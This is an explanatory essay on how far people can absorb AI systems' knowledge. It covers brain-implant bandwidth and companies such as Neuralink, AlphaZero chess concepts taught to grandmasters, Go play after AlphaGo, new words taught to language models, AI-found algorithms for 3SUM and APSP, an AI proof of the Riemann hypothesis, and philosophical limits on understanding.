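Better hardware may not make people communicate much faster. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. They get similar figures for speech, video games and memory contests. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, so almost all of that information has no separate effect on what people do. They conclude that a brain implant would not let its user communicate faster than ordinary language does.

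Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that this leaves out the fast and mostly unconscious control of movement. A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to what they see and feel, and a count of keystrokes includes none of these adjustments. The estimate also depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister count which key a typist presses but not exactly how hard, because only which key is pressed affects the text.

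This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain is slow, but it gives less support to the proposal to merge with AI. That proposal concerns questions, plans and decisions, which are the deliberate choices the estimate describes. An implant could still use the faster kind of control, for example to move a robotic arm with many joints, but that wouldn't help its user keep up with an AI system's reasoning.

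Results from implants are consistent with a limit of this kind, though they can't prove it. At one bit per character, T15's 56 words a minute come to about 5 bits a second. His cursor reached 2.9 bits a second on a grid of 196 squares, or about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. The record in a 2017 study was 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink has since reported more than 10 bits a second for one participant, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) on the enthusiast site Tesla North, slightly above the 8 to 10 that able-bodied people reach with a mouse. If mouse speed reflects how fast people pick targets, cursor implants are already close to the point where the user is slower than the implant.

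A device can carry much more than that. In *Think Fast*, the implant company Paradromics reports that its device reached over 200 bits a second on a benchmark the company designed. The benchmark measures how much information the hardware can extract from neurons, so the result doesn't show that a person could decide what to say at that rate.

### The developers in late 2026

Neuralink has moved furthest towards a commercial product. In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company calls the trial, named LINK, the first of its kind in the US for an implanted brain-computer interface. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. Silverman's *Elon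 Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the implant remains experimental and that Neuralink has not said how many people will join the trial or how long it will last. In a British trial, seven people have received the implant, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, published by the hospital that runs it. The company's speech implant is at an earlier stage, in a feasibility study that Clinical Trials Finder lists as still recruiting.

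Other companies are trying to make the surgery less invasive. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe Synchron's Stentrode, which sits inside a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience's thin film, which lies on the surface of the brain. Both avoid pushing electrodes into the cortex, but they record brain activity in less detail.

Merge Labs and several newer companies want to avoid electrodes. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. Aleph argues that a general-purpose interface has to cover much of the brain, because thoughts are spread widely across it, and that 1,000 electrodes sample at most 0.001% of it. That is a fair criticism of using electrodes to read thoughts, though T15 speaks with only 256 electrodes. Ultrasound that tracks blood flow is limited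 by speed rather than coverage. Blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, while a decoder for fluent speech has to distinguish sounds that last less than a tenth of a second.

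## Learning machine concepts through language and practice

People already learn unfamiliar ideas without an implant, through examples, explanations and practice. The most direct test of whether they can learn a machine's ideas this way comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that people might lack. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters.

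### From network activity to chess puzzles

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the network's activity. They represent it as a vector, v, that gives a position a higher score the more strongly the concept is present. They found and filtered these vectors as follows:

1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on ideas that the program learned late in training.
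2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They looked for a vector that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step t:

 v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is a layer's activity in the chosen line and z⁻ₜ its activity in a rejected one. If these are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 4), the vector (0, 1, 0) passes because it scores 5 on the chosen line and 3 on the rejected one. The method favors vectors that use few units. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, it reverses the inequality.
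3. They checked that another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked that the concept was new. They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activity in human games, then from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

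About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. For each remaining candidate, Schut and colleagues found other positions in which the same vector separated the chosen line from the rejected ones. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Passing the novelty check shows that a concept is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's. The concept may still not be new to people, because a grandmaster might know an idea that seldom comes up in play.

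In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but the grandmaster had not seen it done this way and called the move "clever".

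### Four grandmasters

The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world title holders. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The players received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

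| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error does not fit their other figures. Players solve whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls that average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be more than luck, but by a much smaller margin than they suggest.

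The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the student networks had such a comparison. We therefore can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for strange moves anyway. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

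Because of the filters, the grandmasters saw only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn quickly from examples. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been useful and hard to teach. The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it gives little indication of how much.

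### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. The best Go programs had moved away from human play in some respects, and from 2017 professionals could study with such programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

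The quality of Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points, even though other moves had also improved.

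Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games are already unique by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, which would have taken them out of any memorised sequence.

These are trends over time, so something else could have caused them. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps test this possibility. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

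Human and machine behaviour in Go has also converged because people changed how they play. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human players' moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017.

Human go players are far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the program's rating at 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of that gap comes from the program's speed and search depth, which a person could not acquire through study.

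### Coining words for machine concepts

The grandmasters and Go professionals learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words for the concepts they don't share. Familiar words can mislead researchers, who may call something in a network "sentiment" and then assume it matches the human idea. A description avoids this problem but may be too long to use, just as it would be impractical to define "house" every time we mentioned one.

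Their method teaches a new word to a language model:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary. Like every token, it has a list of numbers, its embedding, that the model reads in place of the word.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. Pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding by gradient descent until the model favours the first kind of response. All the other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

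In one test, Google's Gemma model guessed a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer. With a new word for "varied", its guesses spread out and the chance rose steeply. Another new word meant a response that Gemma would rate as good. When asked for extremely good answers in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite.

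A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The model could also explain the words in English, although its training had included no definitions. Replacing each word with the model's own explanation still moved the model 83% of the way.

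Some of the explanations worked on models but made no sense to people. When asked for synonyms of a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16. This also worked on a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models evidently share an association with "lack" that English speakers don't have.

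Most of these experiments taught a model concepts that people already understood, such as brevity and flattery. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because a person can use a word correctly in a request without knowing what it means to the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make this point, and they expect new words to help only with concepts just beyond what the learner already understands. AlphaZero's concepts were within that range for the grandmasters but would not have been for a beginner.

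### An AI algorithm that people simplified

Mathematics is a harder test than chess, because a proof is supposed to show why something is true. In 2026 AI systems produced many proofs that no person had found, and mathematicians have had very different experiences reading them.

The most encouraging case concerns two standard problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Many researchers had assumed that no method could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny,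 since for a million numbers n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n². But the result refutes two assumptions on which a large body of theory rested.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches and failed, then worked to understand it, and simplified, strengthened and extended it. The model's algorithm builds on a method for multiplying tables of numbers that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and on an earlier identity by Arnold Schönhage. It skips the parts of the calculation that only affect unneeded entries.

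Within the same month, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a shorter argument with weaker exponents. It starts from an identity that anyone who remembers school algebra can check:

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

The sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3, with p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Suppose the goal is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, and every x and y is 1. The three brackets come to 14, 22 and −7. They add up to 29, and subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 23.

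This method uses seven multiplications instead of two for each answer, but the x's and y's can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them to let many answers use the same products. Each answer needs one product of its own and shares the other six. If every shared product serves 81 answers, each answer takes an average of 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07, multiplications instead of two. Repeating this on larger and larger tables reduces the total work, as long as there aren't too many extra additions.

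People could follow this machine discovery and soon explained it in simpler terms. It helped that the discovery was built from human ideas and that experts had already been exploring similar ones. Karingula and Lovett also used AI to help explain it, with a large group of agents searching for simplifications.

### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the opposite case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he released about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day.

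People can trust a proof in Lean after reading only the statement it proves and the definitions it uses. They need much more to learn from it, and Alpöge released no explanatory paper. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

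*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. They note that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On their view, a flawed argument that teaches its readers something deserves more to be called a proof than a flawless one that nobody can read. But this dispute is about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true either way and mathematicians can rely on it in other work. De Toffoli and Duede are right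 that mathematicians still lack the insight they hoped a proof would bring.

It is less clear that the proof contains ideas people couldn't grasp. Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person can. Alpöge has also said of his own proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". People have written very long proofs too, such as the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, which originally took about a hundred authors more than 10,000 pages. So far, the main obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof appears to be its length.

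### Could some ideas be beyond people altogether?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a way of thinking we could never translate is incoherent. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can do this only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. If we could translate nothing they said, we would have no reason to think they were speaking a language. If we could translate most of it, we could attribute the rest to either different concepts or different opinions, and nothing would settle which description was right.

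AlphaZero's queen sacrifice illustrates Davidson's second case. We could say that the program has a concept that grandmasters lack, or that it has the same concepts of material and king safety but disagrees with them about which matters more in that position. Schut and colleagues lean towards the second description when they suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant.

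Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists may go beyond what we could recognise. People who never develop past a mental age of nine can't understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, relativity would still be true, and some other species might understand it. By the same reasoning, something could understand truths that we can't. A chess engine makes the objection more concrete, because its wins show that it has some ability whether or not anyone can translate what it is doing. Davidson's argument is more reassuring about language models, because they write in human languages and must therefore share a great deal with us. But it doesn't guarantee that we could follow everything they do.

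The physicist David Deutsch defends a bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people can understand anything that can be understood. He argues that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and that a brain with a pencil and paper can do the same. He concludes that another mind could be faster than ours or have more memory, but could not think in a way that we can't. He adds that people can use technology to make up for their lack of speed and memory.

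One objection is that carrying out a program is different from understanding it. Someone could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what the text was about. Deutsch can answer that people create explanations as well as follow instructions, but the universality of computers doesn't prove that people can create every explanation.

The other objection is that a person wouldn't live long enough to do a large model's computation by hand, even if it is possible in principle. A model with 100 billion weights does at least 100 billion multiplications to produce one token, if it uses all its weights. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years.

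### Too long, or impossible

An idea that people could not understand with any amount of teaching, time or note-taking is different from one that would only take more steps than anyone could finish. In the second case, people can often shorten the steps. They can divide the work, although then no single person may understand the whole, or invent concepts that each stand for many simpler ones. If every new concept sums up ten earlier ones, six layers of concepts cover a million details. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for new words on these grounds, but accept that ordinary language might be able to describe any concept at sufficient length.

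However, some theorems have no short proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a statement is a theorem in a standard system of axioms. If we could calculate a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement, a computer could decide this by trying every proof up to that limit. No such limit can therefore be calculated, and some short theorems must have only enormously long proofs in that system. An AI system might find such a proof, but no explanation would make it short, though new axioms might.

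Nobody has shown that any AI result so far is of this kind. The 3SUM proof became simpler within weeks. The Riemann proof has been public for only a short time, and its author expects that much of it could be cut. In chess, the grandmasters failed to improve on five concepts, but they had seen only four examples of each, so this doesn't show that they couldn't learn them. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero. If the players kept improving, the obstacle would have been time. If they stopped improving well short of AlphaZero's choices, that would be some evidence of a deeper limit, though a better teacher might still help them improve further.

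Even if people could understand any one machine idea, they could not study them all. OpenAI released hundreds of AI solutions to open mathematical questions in October 2026 alone, and a mathematician who spends a year on one has to leave the others unread.
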